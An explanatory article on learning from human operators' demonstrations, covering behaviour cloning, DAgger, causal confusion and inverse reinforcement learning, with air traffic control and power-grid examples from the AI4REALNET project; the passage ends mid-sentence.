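# Learning from human operators by imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, and what these methods assume about demonstrations

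## What human-AI co-learning is and how demonstrations enter it

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn how to act from recordings of somebody acting. The recordings may come from a driver, a person steering a robot arm by remote control, or a dispatcher in a power grid control room. The person recorded is the operator, who does the job the AI is learning and may later work beside it. Human-AI co-learning is a more demanding arrangement in which the human and the AI each change through working with the other. A natural way to combine the two is to train a system on recordings of operators and then let it keep learning as it works with them. How well this can work depends on what the recordings show about the people in them, and every method of learning from recordings makes assumptions about those people.

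An air traffic controller is responsible for one sector, a bounded block of airspace. Aircraft cross the sector on different routes and at different heights, and the controller's first duty is to keep every pair of them at least a fixed minimum distance apart. The controller does this by giving short radio instructions, such as to turn left, climb or slow down. A computer logs the radar picture and every instruction. After a few years the log holds a very large number of decisions by people who are good at the job, which makes it an attractive source of training data for an AI.

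### The decision problem

A learning algorithm needs a formal description of the task, usually a Markov decision process. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, write this process as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, H⟩ and consider it suitable for power grids, railways and air traffic.

S is the set of states. A state s describes the situation at one moment. For the controller, it consists of the position, height, speed and heading of every aircraft, the route each one has clearance to fly, and the wind. A is the set of actions, which here are the possible instructions, including saying nothing. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ comes next when the controller takes action a in state s. Transitions are probabilistic because pilots respond at different speeds and the wind shifts. The reward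 function R(s, a) defines the goal of the task by assigning a number to taking action a in state s. A designer might set a very large penalty for two aircraft that come too close and small penalties for extra miles flown. H is the horizon, the number of steps. If the log records a snapshot every ten seconds, an hour of work has H = 360.

The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whoever designs the state must therefore include any history that affects what happens next. For example, if a pilot has twice been slow to answer, and that makes a third delay more likely, s must include this slowness or the description is wrong.

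A policy is a rule for acting. It gives, for each state s and step t, the probability π_t(a | s) of choosing each action a. Its score is the total reward it can expect over the whole horizon:

J(π) = E_π [ R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H) ]

E means the average over the randomness in both the policy's choices and the world. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible J.

Often nobody sees the full state. Mussi and colleagues also describe a partially observable version of the problem, in which the decision-maker receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a), which depends on the hidden state s′ and the action a that led to it. A radar screen, for example, shows where an aircraft is but not what its pilot intends.

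In reinforcement learning, a program searches for a good policy by trying actions, collecting rewards and shifting towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Applying this to air traffic control raises two problems. Nobody will let a half-trained program experiment on real aircraft, so it has to practise in a simulator. Someone also has to define R, the reward function. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues list aims that air traffic staff trade off, such as safety against capacity and flexibility against predictability. Experienced staff make these trade-offs every working day, but they may not be able to state the weights as numbers.

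### Learning from demonstrations

Recordings seem to avoid both obstacles. A demonstration records a sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them, τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H), and a demonstration set D is a collection of these recordings. The sequence doesn't include rewards or show what would have happened if the controller had given the other instructions they considered.

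Behaviour cloning applies ordinary supervised learning to the set of demonstrations. The situation is the input, the operator's action is the correct answer, and training looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) uses the same recordings to infer a reward function R under which the operator's actions were sensible.

Imitation learning is the wider family, and behaviour cloning belongs to it because it produces a policy. Inverse RL produces only a reward function, and becomes a form of imitation learning once a planner or a reinforcement learner turns that reward into a policy. From the controller's log, behaviour cloning may learn that when two aircraft converge at a certain angle, the controller turns the slower one behind the faster. Inverse RL may recover the reason, for example that the controller will accept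 a few extra miles for a wider margin. If that reason is correct, the inferred reward should carry over to new situations better than the cloned policy.

In this basic form, both methods train only the AI, by fitting it to archived recordings of the operator's actions. The operator need not know about the training, which may begin after they have retired.

### What co-learning adds

Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022), in *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, define co-learning as a process in which "collaborating partners adapt to each other and learn together over time". They credit the idea to *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning* (van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2019). They also insist that the learning must come from the collaboration itself, which excludes partners who each improve in separate training before working together.

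The 2019 paper also lists what a machine partner would need, which Mussi and colleagues summarise as six internal models. A taxonomy model holds the shared vocabulary, and a team model holds the working agreements, including who does what. The task model covers states, actions and their outcomes. A self-model describes the machine's own goals and abilities, and a "theory of mind" model describes the human's. The communication model governs what passes between the two. An archive of demonstrations supplies rather little of this. A cloned policy is a fragment of a task model. An inferred reward function fits better under theory of mind, for which the machine may either ask the human about goals and intentions or infer them by watching. Demonstrations enter co-learning by the second route. They add almost nothing to the team model when the person recorded was working alone.

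Co-learning also differs from human approval of AI advice. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a person and a machine facing the same decision, but co-learning requires both to change as a result, whatever the interface. If a program proposes a turn and the controller accepts it, the traffic changes, but the program and the controller may not. In *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026) compare a system that only gives recommendations to a mathematics teacher who only gives answers. They argue that the operator at best learns something by accident and at worst loses skill. Their paper is conceptual, and the argument rests on theories of learning rather than measurements.

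Researchers have not fully settled whether the partners must intend to learn. The 2024 position paper requires a mutual and explicit learning objective. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues also describe an explicit objective, but they allow that co-learning can happen implicitly while people work on the task. *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) includes both emergent learning, which arises during the work, and intentional learning, which comes from situations designed to produce it. Emergent learning is the bigger problem for the use of recordings, because it changes the operator without anyone having planned or noted it.

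In the 2022 study, one of two experiments from this group, a participant and a robot searched a simulated town for earthquake victims. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot according to a strict protocol (the "Wizard of Oz" technique). The designers omitted from the robot's knowledge the fact that the team has to inspect nearby buildings again after a second earthquake. Half of the teams then went through prescribed exchanges meant to reveal such gaps. Participants in those teams understood the robot and the teamwork better, but the collaboration was no more fluent and the teams performed no better.

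The 2025 study replaced the hidden experimenter with a program and gave each partner knowledge the other lacked. For instance, only the robot could tell when an earthquake was coming, and only the human knew that mud slows movement. Of the participants who received explanations, assignments and prompts to reflect, 78% learned to recognise a coming earthquake, compared with 36% of those who had to learn from the robot's behaviour alone. The first group was also in the open less often when earthquakes struck. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other measures of team performance, and the first group reported a higher mental load.

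The machine did not learn from data in either experiment. In the 2022 study, the robot was a person following instructions. In the 2025 study, it switched to a new behaviour when the participant met a condition that the programmers had set in advance. Van den Bosch and colleagues call the 2025 study a first step towards research on learning in both directions. Some simulated robots do learn while working with a participant, in similarly simple tasks. But the 2022 and 2025 studies test the human half of co-learning, and even there better understanding did not reliably lead to better results.

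### AI4REALNET and its three modes of work

The most direct attempt to bring co-learning to professional operators is AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union and Switzerland. It covers power grids, railways and air traffic management, and representatives of network operators in all three helped describe its use cases. Each use case involves a sequence of decisions under time pressure. Grid engineers relieve overloaded lines by reconnecting parts of the network or shifting generation. Railway dispatchers change a train's speed, path or platform after a disruption, and a local change can spread delays across the network. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split a sector in two or merge it with its neighbour, which is slower work than keeping aircraft apart inside one sector.

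*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) sets out the project's three modes of work. In one of them, AI-assisted full human control, the system gathers and integrates information and may suggest good courses of action, but the operator carries out every action. For example, an air traffic controller might see two aircraft highlighted as a likely conflict and several ways to resolve it, then choose one and speak to the pilots.

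In joint human-AI decision-making, the human and the AI can each observe, decide and act on their own. They work in parallel, so they must tell each other who is doing what and when. Leyli-abadi and colleagues see room for co-learning here because each party observes the other's behaviour. They add that co-learning may call for less automation at the moment of action, with the AI making specific proposals that the operator can accept, reject or modify. Co-learning can therefore still use an accept-or-reject screen, provided that the operator's answers change the AI and the exchange teaches the operator something.

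Even under full AI-based control, a human operator directs the AI's simple, self-contained functions towards a task. When something fails, the operator must be able to take over detailed control. This is hard because, as the project's researchers point out, people lose skills they do not use.

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's public report for the year to September 2025, uses the term "human–AI co-learning" for the middle mode, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call joint decision-making. Joint decision-making can happen without co-learning. For example, an air traffic controller and a program could divide the aircraft in a sector between them for years without either one learning anything.

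The design includes demonstrations, since learning from the operator's actions is one of the framework's eight core functions. In the sector-planning case, the AI learns from logged interactions with supervisors. According to the 2024 position paper, inverse RL should yield "human-inspired policies" that may make operators readier to accept and trust the system. This expectation needs separate evidence.

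In 2024 the project's members knew of no work that had implemented a co-learning framework that both considers the human's needs and derives from them what the AI must be able to do. Most of the literature was theory or studies in which the artificial partner did not learn or was a person posing as an AI. A year later, in their paper on safety-critical networks, Mussi and colleagues still described real-world examples as limited.

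GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans for preventing overloaded lines. An optimiser produces plans that differ from one another so that operators can compare advantages and drawbacks instead of approving a single answer. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the tool offers only the first mode, AI-assisted full human control. It does not directly address the operators' learning, and co-learning methods for it remain to be developed. They want the tool to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more advanced mode. This caution is reasonable, but it means that the best-known deployment provides no evidence yet on whether co-learning works.

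Later project results add methods but do not change this picture. CORDIS lists inverse RL and adjustable autonomy among the advances in co-learning. It also lists an imitation-learning agent that outperformed reinforcement-learning baselines, but this is not by itself progress in learning from operators, since a program can also imitate another program. The report describes simulation environments and test protocols, but no co-learning in a live control room. In April 2026, Hamouche and colleagues still described proof of concept in evaluation studies as a project aim.

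### What the methods assume about the operator

Training an AI on a controller's log so that it can later work beside the controller requires six main assumptions about the log and the controller. Not every method needs all six, and some were designed specifically to avoid one of them.

1. The records cover what the learner will meet. Good controllers resolve conflicts early, so their logs contain few situations in which two aircraft are already dangerously close. An AI that makes a small error may soon find itself in traffic that no controller ever allowed to develop.

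2. The learner sees what the human saw. The log holds the radar picture and the instructions. The controller may also have heard hesitation in a pilot's voice, or taken a call from the neighbouring sector. The person then acted on one observation, and the AI has to account for the action from another.

3. Actions serve a goal. Inverse RL supposes that some reward function lies behind the recorded choices. A controller may also turn an aircraft out of habit, or because local procedure prescribes it, and the log looks the same in each case.

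4. Errors follow a known pattern. Nobody acts perfectly on what they want, so a method that infers goals from actions needs a rationality model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does. A common one makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Mussi and colleagues give an example that such a model could easily miss: a tendency to take riskier decisions towards the end of a shift.

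5. The demonstrator is competent and consistent. Behaviour cloning copies whatever is in the record, poor decisions included. An archive also pools many people, and two able controllers may resolve the same conflict in opposite ways.

6. The demonstrator does not change. Training on an archive treats the controller as a fixed source of data. Yet a controller who starts to work with the AI will begin to anticipate it, leave some aircraft to it and watch others more closely, and the earlier recordings then describe somebody who no longer works that way. With the first five assumptions it is an open question, for any given log, whether they hold. Co-learning sets out to make the sixth one false.

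## Behaviour cloning and the assumption that the recorded situations are enough

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to turn an operator's log into a policy. Skilled operators rarely get into trouble, so their logs may contain no example of how to recover from a mistake that the cloned policy makes.

### From log to policy

An engineer starts by cutting the log into pairs, each with a situation s and the action a that the operator took in it. For an air traffic controller, one pair might hold the radar picture at a given moment and the instruction to turn left twenty degrees. The engineer then picks a policy class Π, the set of policies that training will search. This is usually a neural network of fixed shape, where each setting of the weights gives one policy. Written out, the training objective is:

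π̂ = the policy π in Π that maximises Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aₜⁱ | sₜⁱ)

Here i runs over the n recordings and t over the H steps of each. The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum and penalises confident mistakes. A recorded action lowers the sum by 0.7 if the policy gave it probability 0.5, and by 4.6 if the policy gave it 0.01. The engineer checks the result on recordings kept out of training. In use, the clone computes a probability for each action in the current situation, then either draws an action at random using these probabilities or takes the most probable one.

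The objective contains no reward, so the penalty when the clone gives the recorded turn a low probability is the same whether the nearest other aircraft is eight or eighty miles away.

Behaviour cloning goes back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964, according to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). In 1988 Dean Pomerleau presented ALVINN, a neural network that followed roads by mapping camera images to steering directions. In 1992 Claude Sammut and colleagues logged people flying a simulated aircraft and used the logs to build decision trees (nested if-then rules) that worked the controls. Michael Bain and Sammut set out behavioural cloning as a general framework in 1995. Pomerleau had already found a problem with learning from skilled demonstrators. A good driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the training data contains no examples of steering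 back from the edge. To fix this, he shifted the camera images artificially and computed the steering that would bring the vehicle back.

The log-probability objective is now standard. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the basis of robot policies trained on large sets of human demonstrations. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) points out that language models are trained with it too, with the next word as the action.

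### Why small errors compound

Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability 0.01 at each step of a 50-step task. If it loses one step with every error and then recovers, the expected loss is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 steps.

Now suppose the clone never recovers, so every step from the first error on is lost. The probability of losing step t is the probability of at least one error by then, 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing this over 50 steps gives an expected loss of about 10.9. Over 100 steps, the expected loss is 1 with recovery and about 37 without it, so doubling the length of the task doubles the loss with recovery and more than triples the loss without it. For the hour of air traffic control with H = 360, the expected loss is 3.6 with recovery and about 264 without it.

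Both clones would score 99% on the held-out recordings, so this test can't distinguish them. It measures only how well a clone predicts the operator's actions in situations the operator encountered.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a general limit in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it in terms of costs. Written with rewards, and with π_op for the operator's policy, it is:

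J(π_op) − J(π̂) ≤ H²ε

ε is the probability that the clone disagrees with the operator, averaged over the situations that the operator visits. The reward at each step must lie between 0 and 1. The argument is short when the operator always takes the same action in the same situation. Until its first disagreement the clone has done exactly what the operator would have done, so it is still in familiar territory and its error rate there applies. The chance that it has disagreed at least once by any given step is therefore at most Hε. After that, assume the worst, a loss of 1 at every step. H steps with an expected loss of at most Hε each give H²ε.

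The bound is so pessimistic because it makes no assumptions about the task. With ε = 0.01 and H = 50, it allows a loss of 25. But it cannot be improved in general, because in some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the horizon.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that can be tighter, but ε must then be the error rate in the situations that the clone itself reaches. If u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss when the operator takes over straight afterwards, the total loss is at most uHε. In many tasks u is small. For example, a controller can correct a slightly wide turn with one more instruction. But if the clone has sent an aircraft down through another's level, u is as large as it can be, and the bound is no better than the earlier one.

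### DAgger and what it asks of the operator

For the clone to have a low error rate in the situations it gets into, the training data must include those situations. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this purpose called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The operator does the task, and the engineer trains a first clone on the recordings.
2. The clone does the task, and the computer stores every situation it gets into.
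3. The operator states, for each stored situation, what the right action would have been.
4. The engineer adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new clone on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer keeps the clone that does best on validation runs.

In early rounds the operator may also make some of the decisions in step 2, so that a poor clone does not fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach. After enough rounds, some clone in the sequence has a loss of at most uHε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations gathered so far. This bound is low only if the policy class contains a policy that makes few errors both in the operator's situations and in those the clones reach through their mistakes.

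In the first test, a human player steered a kart around a track floating in space in the game *Super Tux Kart*, and a linear controller learned from 25-by-19-pixel images. More laps of ordinary demonstrations didn't help the cloned controller, because good laps are much alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In the second test, on *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the plain clone got stuck whenever it ended up right against one.

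*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) uses a robot task to test whether DAgger's advantage comes simply from having more labels. With 26,373 labels in both cases, success was 66.7% when the labels came from the teacher's own runs and 87.8% when they covered situations the learner had reached. With 111,555 labels, the plain clone reached only 78.8%, while DAgger reached 90.7%. In this task, at least, where the labels came from mattered more than how many there were. The teacher was a trained policy, though, which unlike a human operator can label a hundred thousand situations without tiring.

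A human operator has a harder job in step 3, where a controller must judge traffic problems that someone else created. Controllers who take over a position at a shift change get a briefing first, because the screen doesn't show everything they need to know. The controller must also say what they would do without seeing the result. If the human and the clone share control during the run, frequent switching disturbs the system, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) cites this as a reason experts find it hard to give good corrections. HG-DAgger, a later variant, lets the person decide when to take over.

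For air traffic, step 2 also has to be done in a simulator, which reproduces only the problems its designers anticipated. One alternative, also suited to a simulator, is to disturb the system slightly while the operator is in control, so that the operator demonstrates recoveries without having to label anyone else's mistakes.

DAgger corrects only distribution shift. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), clones trained to annotate animal movements scored 0% on two tasks, both before and after DAgger. The study concludes that they failed because the tasks were too hard rather than because errors compounded. With only 50 extra recordings per task, this isn't certain, but the clones never placed any markers, which does not look like gradual drift.

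### Whether compounding is inevitable

The quadratic bound long served as the main theoretical argument for involving the operator in training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened it considerably. They showed that a clone trained on the log-probability objective satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_op) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and n is the number of recordings. H does not appear, but if every step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, no longer with its square.

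This result is compatible with the worked example, where the loss grew faster than the horizon, because the example fixes the error rate at 0.01 per step however long the task is. The chance of at least one error therefore rises from 39% over 50 steps to 63% over 100. Foster and colleagues bound this chance over the whole run, and their bound depends on the number of recordings, not their length. Longer recordings contain more decisions, so training on them lowers the error rate per step. Maximising the log-probability has this effect because it amounts to fitting the probability of entire runs. Counting wrong predictions, as the older analysis did, does not guarantee this.

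The result requires that the policy class contain the operator's policy, that one set of weights serve for every step, and that the operator always do the same thing in the same situation. With separate weights for each step, log|Π| itself grows with H, and the dependence on H² returns. If the operator varies, the loss may shrink only as 1/√n, and the number of recordings needed can again grow with H² when every step earns reward. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these three conditions, asking the operator for labels cannot do better in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clones worse. The demonstrators there were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so a network could easily represent their policies, as the first condition requires.

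A year later, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the loss can be much worse than quadratic. In some tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a joint, a smooth clone's error when it acts on its own exceeds its error on the operator's situations by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This holds even when the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, and the operator's policy is smooth and deterministic.

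In the proof, the learner could be in either of two worlds, each with its own operator, and has too little data to tell which. Each operator's behaviour keeps their own world stable but would destabilise the other world. Whichever operator the clone copies, it may be in the other operator's world, where a tiny error grows at every step. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would not imitate either operator. The result covers every method that learns only from the recordings, including inverse RL that never interacts with the environment.

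Both theorems are correct, and they differ mainly in the kind of action involved. Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the clone to match the operator exactly most of the time, which is possible when the choices are discrete, such as "turn left" and "turn right". With continuous actions, a clone that turns a joint by 3.01 degrees when the operator turned it by 3.00 counts as wrong, so the guarantee can't be achieved even when the clone comes very close. Controllers mostly give instructions in round numbers, so cloning them is closer to the favourable, discrete case, while cloning a person who steers a robot arm by remote control is closer to the continuous one.

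Cao and Xie connect the two cases by rounding continuous actions into bins, a common practice in robotics. The log-probability result then applies, but rounding adds a loss that no amount of data removes. They show that this loss grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and a small change in the situation changes the policy's action probabilities only slightly. They also note that ordinary smoothness of a deterministic policy is not enough to prevent exponential growth.

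Simchowitz and colleagues list other remedies. The clone may use a more complicated kind of policy, such as one whose randomness depends on the situation or one that commits to several actions at a time (action chunking). Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations. A steady, skilled operator produces the least spread, which is one reason why *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats deliberately varied data collection as a remedy alongside chunking. If the system is unstable, using a more complicated kind of policy no longer helps.

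The impossibility result also depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to actions. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) reports better guarantees when the dynamics are known and the operator is consistent, in the simpler setting of finitely many situations. This matters for power grids because engineers have good simulators of the physics, which can predict where a clone's action leads, though not what the operator would do.

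Most of these results concern imaginary operators or programs, but Lazzati and colleagues used recordings of people, with 50 successful demonstrations for each of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. They found that a person's action was easier to predict from what the camera showed ten steps earlier than from the current image. This could not happen if people acted only on the present situation and the camera showed everything that matters. The theorems of Foster and colleagues assume an operator who does act only on the present situation, which is at best an approximation for human recordings. Lazzati and colleagues also found that, in these tasks, a clone that chose one action at a time from a suitably old image did as well as one that committed to whole chunks of actions.

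The other condition in doubt is that the policy class contains the operator's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when this condition fails, a learner can still avoid amplifying errors in principle, but there is a limit to how far any efficient algorithm can do so. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find a new use for the operator's labels in this case. Their learner only has to be able to represent the operator's value function, which gives the total reward to expect after each action if the operator carries on from there. This can be much simpler than the policy, because it ignores any elaborate habits a controller has in choosing between two equally good turns. Such a learner can match the operator's performance if the operator labels the situations the learner itself reaches.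 If it has only recordings, the amount of data it needs grows with the complexity of the operator's policies or with the number of possible situations.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds another case for interaction, in which the operator makes random slips and the learner has to match what the operator would achieve without them. So the claim that cloning suffices holds when the operator is consistent, the network can represent the operator's behaviour exactly, and the actions are discrete. Human operators may not meet the first two conditions, and those who steer machines by hand don't meet the third.

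### Information that the log leaves out

A network can fail to represent the operator's policy because it is too small, which a larger network would fix, or because the operator acted on something that isn't in the log. Sriraman and colleagues mention the second problem as typical in robotics and driving, where the person has more senses than the machine.

Take a controller who normally lets departing aircraft climb straight to their cruising height. In one case out of ten a colleague in the next sector phones to ask that the aircraft stop lower, and the controller complies. The log shows the instruction but not the call. Write c for the presence or absence of a call. The best that cloning can do is to learn the average over calls:

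π̂(a | s) = Σ_c P(c | s) · π_op(a | s, c)

So the clone gives "stop the climb" a probability of 0.1 every time. If it draws its actions at random, it will stop some climbs for no reason, let others continue after a call, and be wrong 18% of the time. If it always takes the most probable action, it will be wrong in the 10% of cases where somebody had asked for something. A hundred times more data would only improve the estimate of the 0.1.

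DAgger doesn't solve this either. The controller labels stored traffic situations without the phone call, so the label will be to let the aircraft climb. The solution is to record more, for example by logging the calls, but that requires knowing beforehand what operators rely on, which they may not be able to list themselves. Some of it, such as a remark from a colleague across the room, is hard to log anyway.

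A learner can still perform reasonably well when it has less information than the demonstrator. In the *Super Mario Bros.* test, the planning program read the game's internal state while the clones had only features drawn from the image, yet the DAgger clones covered about 3,000 of roughly 4,250 units of distance per stage. But the planner could predict the consequences of each jump exactly, and the information it used to decide when to jump was mostly visible on the screen, whereas a controller may act on information that the learner cannot see.

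### Information that misleads

Giving a clone more information about each situation can also make it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone doesn't brake. With the dashboard covered, the same network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well. De Haan and colleagues called the failure "causal misidentification", and it is now usually called causal confusion.

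An air traffic log could easily contain a signal like that light. Suppose controllers type each new cleared height into the aircraft's label on the screen a moment before they finish speaking, and the log stamps the instruction with the time at which they finish. In the log, the label then changes just before every climb instruction, so a clone may learn to issue the instruction when the label changes. A clone that had learned this would stay silent when it replaced the controller, because nobody would be there to change the label.

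Testing a clone on held-out recordings would miss this problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game, which compared a clone that received the current view with one that also received the car's recent path. The clone with the path predicted held-out human driving better but drove worse. It covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

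The most common misleading clue is the operator's own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with clones that repeat it. A clone could easily learn to do this in air traffic control, where the controller says nothing in most ten-second intervals. If it always continued as before, it would have excellent accuracy but miss the start of every instruction. The clone still needs some history, because people act on what they saw earlier, as the robot recordings of Lazzati and colleagues suggest. The designer has to supply enough of the past to explain the operator's choices, but not so much that the clone can predict them by copying the last action.

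De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, and then find out which subset contains the true causes. They do this either by asking the expert about the situations on which the subsets disagree most, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger, or by trying the candidates out and comparing the rewards. Both methods need more than the recordings. The 2020 copycat study works from recordings alone, but it has to assume that the previous action is the misleading clue. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of the demonstrator's gaze to steer the network towards what the person was looking at. This assumes people look at the things they act on, which is plausible for a pedestrian but not for a phone call.

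### Imitation in power grid control

Among the three domains of the AI4REALNET project, power grids have a well-documented imitation agent. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues built it with partial funding from the project and describe it in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025). The agent relieves overloaded lines by reconfiguring substations. Each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that lines, generators and consumers connect to. Moving a connection from one busbar to the other redirects the flow of power.

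The demonstrator is a program, not a human dispatcher. It waits until some line carries more than 90% of its capacity, then simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the least load. The French grid operator RTE had selected 30 of the 2,030 permitted actions, which was the only human input to the design. An earlier study by de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, also cloned rule-based programs. The aim was speed, since a neural network answers faster than a program that simulates every option, and the clones performed only slightly worse than the originals.

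Hassouna and colleagues change what the clone learns from. Usual cloning gives it a hard label, the single action that the demonstrator took. Their soft label spreads the credit over all actions according to the simulated results. If action a leaves the worst line at a fraction ρ(a) of its capacity, its score is e(a) = 1 − ρ(a), and its share of the label is

exp(e(a)/0.01) / Σ_b exp(e(b)/0.01)

where b runs over all the actions. With three actions that leave the worst line at 85%, 86% and 95%, the shares are about 0.73, 0.27 and practically zero. A hard label would have called the second action wrong, although it is nearly as good as the first.

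The test used a simulated grid of 118 substations in 52 scenarios, each covering a week in five-minute steps, with 20 random seeds. A score of 0 means doing no better than a program that never acts, and 80 means getting through every scenario without a blackout.

| Agent | Mean score | Median survival (of 2,016 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator program | 37.9 | 1,014 |
| Clone with hard labels | 38.3 | 1,048 |
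| Clone with soft labels | 43.8 | 1,293 |
| Soft labels, plus a check against line failures | 44.4 | 1,299 |

All three clones in the table use a graph neural network, which follows the connections of the grid. The best one beat the demonstrator by 17% and also beat two agents based on reinforcement learning. However, it simulates the network's preferred actions before acting, so it is not a pure clone. The last version also tests the ten best actions against the failure of any single line.

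The clone trained on soft labels could outperform its demonstrator because those labels also include a simulated result for every action the demonstrator rejected. The clone trained on hard labels had only the demonstrator's choices, and it performed about as well as the program it copied. A log of a human dispatcher's work would provide only hard labels, with one action per situation and no scores for the others. Engineers could add scores by running a simulator over the log, but these would measure the highest load on any line, which is the programmers' criterion for a good action and may not be the dispatcher's.

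## Inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption that actions reveal a goal

Inverse RL tries to infer the scores missing from a dispatcher's log from the dispatcher's choices, so that the scores reflect the dispatcher's criterion and not a programmer's.

### What an inferred goal is good for

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) treat the reward function as a more succinct and transferable definition of a task than a policy. Like the air traffic staff, they doubted that they could state the weights they gave to different goals when driving.

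Transfer is the benefit researchers mention most. A planner could apply a controller's trade-off between margin and extra miles in a redesigned sector where the old turns no longer make sense. This works only if the inferred reward describes what the controller wants and nothing about the old sector's layout, and if the planner has a model or simulator of the new sector.

Operators could also inspect a goal more easily than the parameters of a neural network. For example, a controller can dispute the claim that a minute inside the safety buffer is as bad as three minutes of delay. This requires a reward made up of quantities that controllers recognise, and recordings that determine the weight of each one. If many sets of reward weights fit the recordings equally well, the controller reviews whichever set the algorithm happened to return.

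Finally, a planner could pursue the goal better than the operator did. For this to work, the operator must sometimes fall short of their own goal, and the method must treat the shortfall as error rather than preference. The inferred reward must also be correct in situations the operator never allowed to develop, because an optimiser will steer towards them if their reward is high.

### A choice between three plans

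Suppose a controller has three workable plans for resolving a conflict. The safety buffer is a margin beyond the legal minimum distance, so entering it is undesirable but allowed.

| Plan | Minutes inside the safety buffer | Minutes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 0 |

This example assumes that the controller wants to minimise w₁ × (minutes in the buffer) + w₂ × (minutes of delay), where neither weight is negative and at least one is above zero. The controller chooses B. Since B's total is no greater than A's, 2w₁ + w₂ ≤ 4w₂, so w₁/w₂ is at most 1.5. Since B's total is no greater than C's, 2w₁ + w₂ ≤ 5w₁, so w₁/w₂ is at least 1/3. We can infer only these two bounds from the choice.

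The next conflict has only two possible plans, (1, 3) and (3, 1). The plan with less time in the buffer is better exactly when w₁ is larger than w₂, but the range from 1/3 to 1.5 includes weights for which this is true and weights for which it is false. We therefore can't tell from the inferred goal which plan is better, even though the choice is much like the one the controller has just made. Watching the controller choose B from the same three plans a thousand times wouldn't narrow the range. If both weights are also allowed to be zero, setting them to zero makes all plans equally good, so any choice by any controller is optimal.

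### Three ways to fit a reward

The early papers mostly replace the fixed horizon H with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the assumption that the demonstrated policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives their condition for a task with finitely many states. Writing P_op for the transition probabilities under the operator's actions and P_a for those under some other action a, it is:

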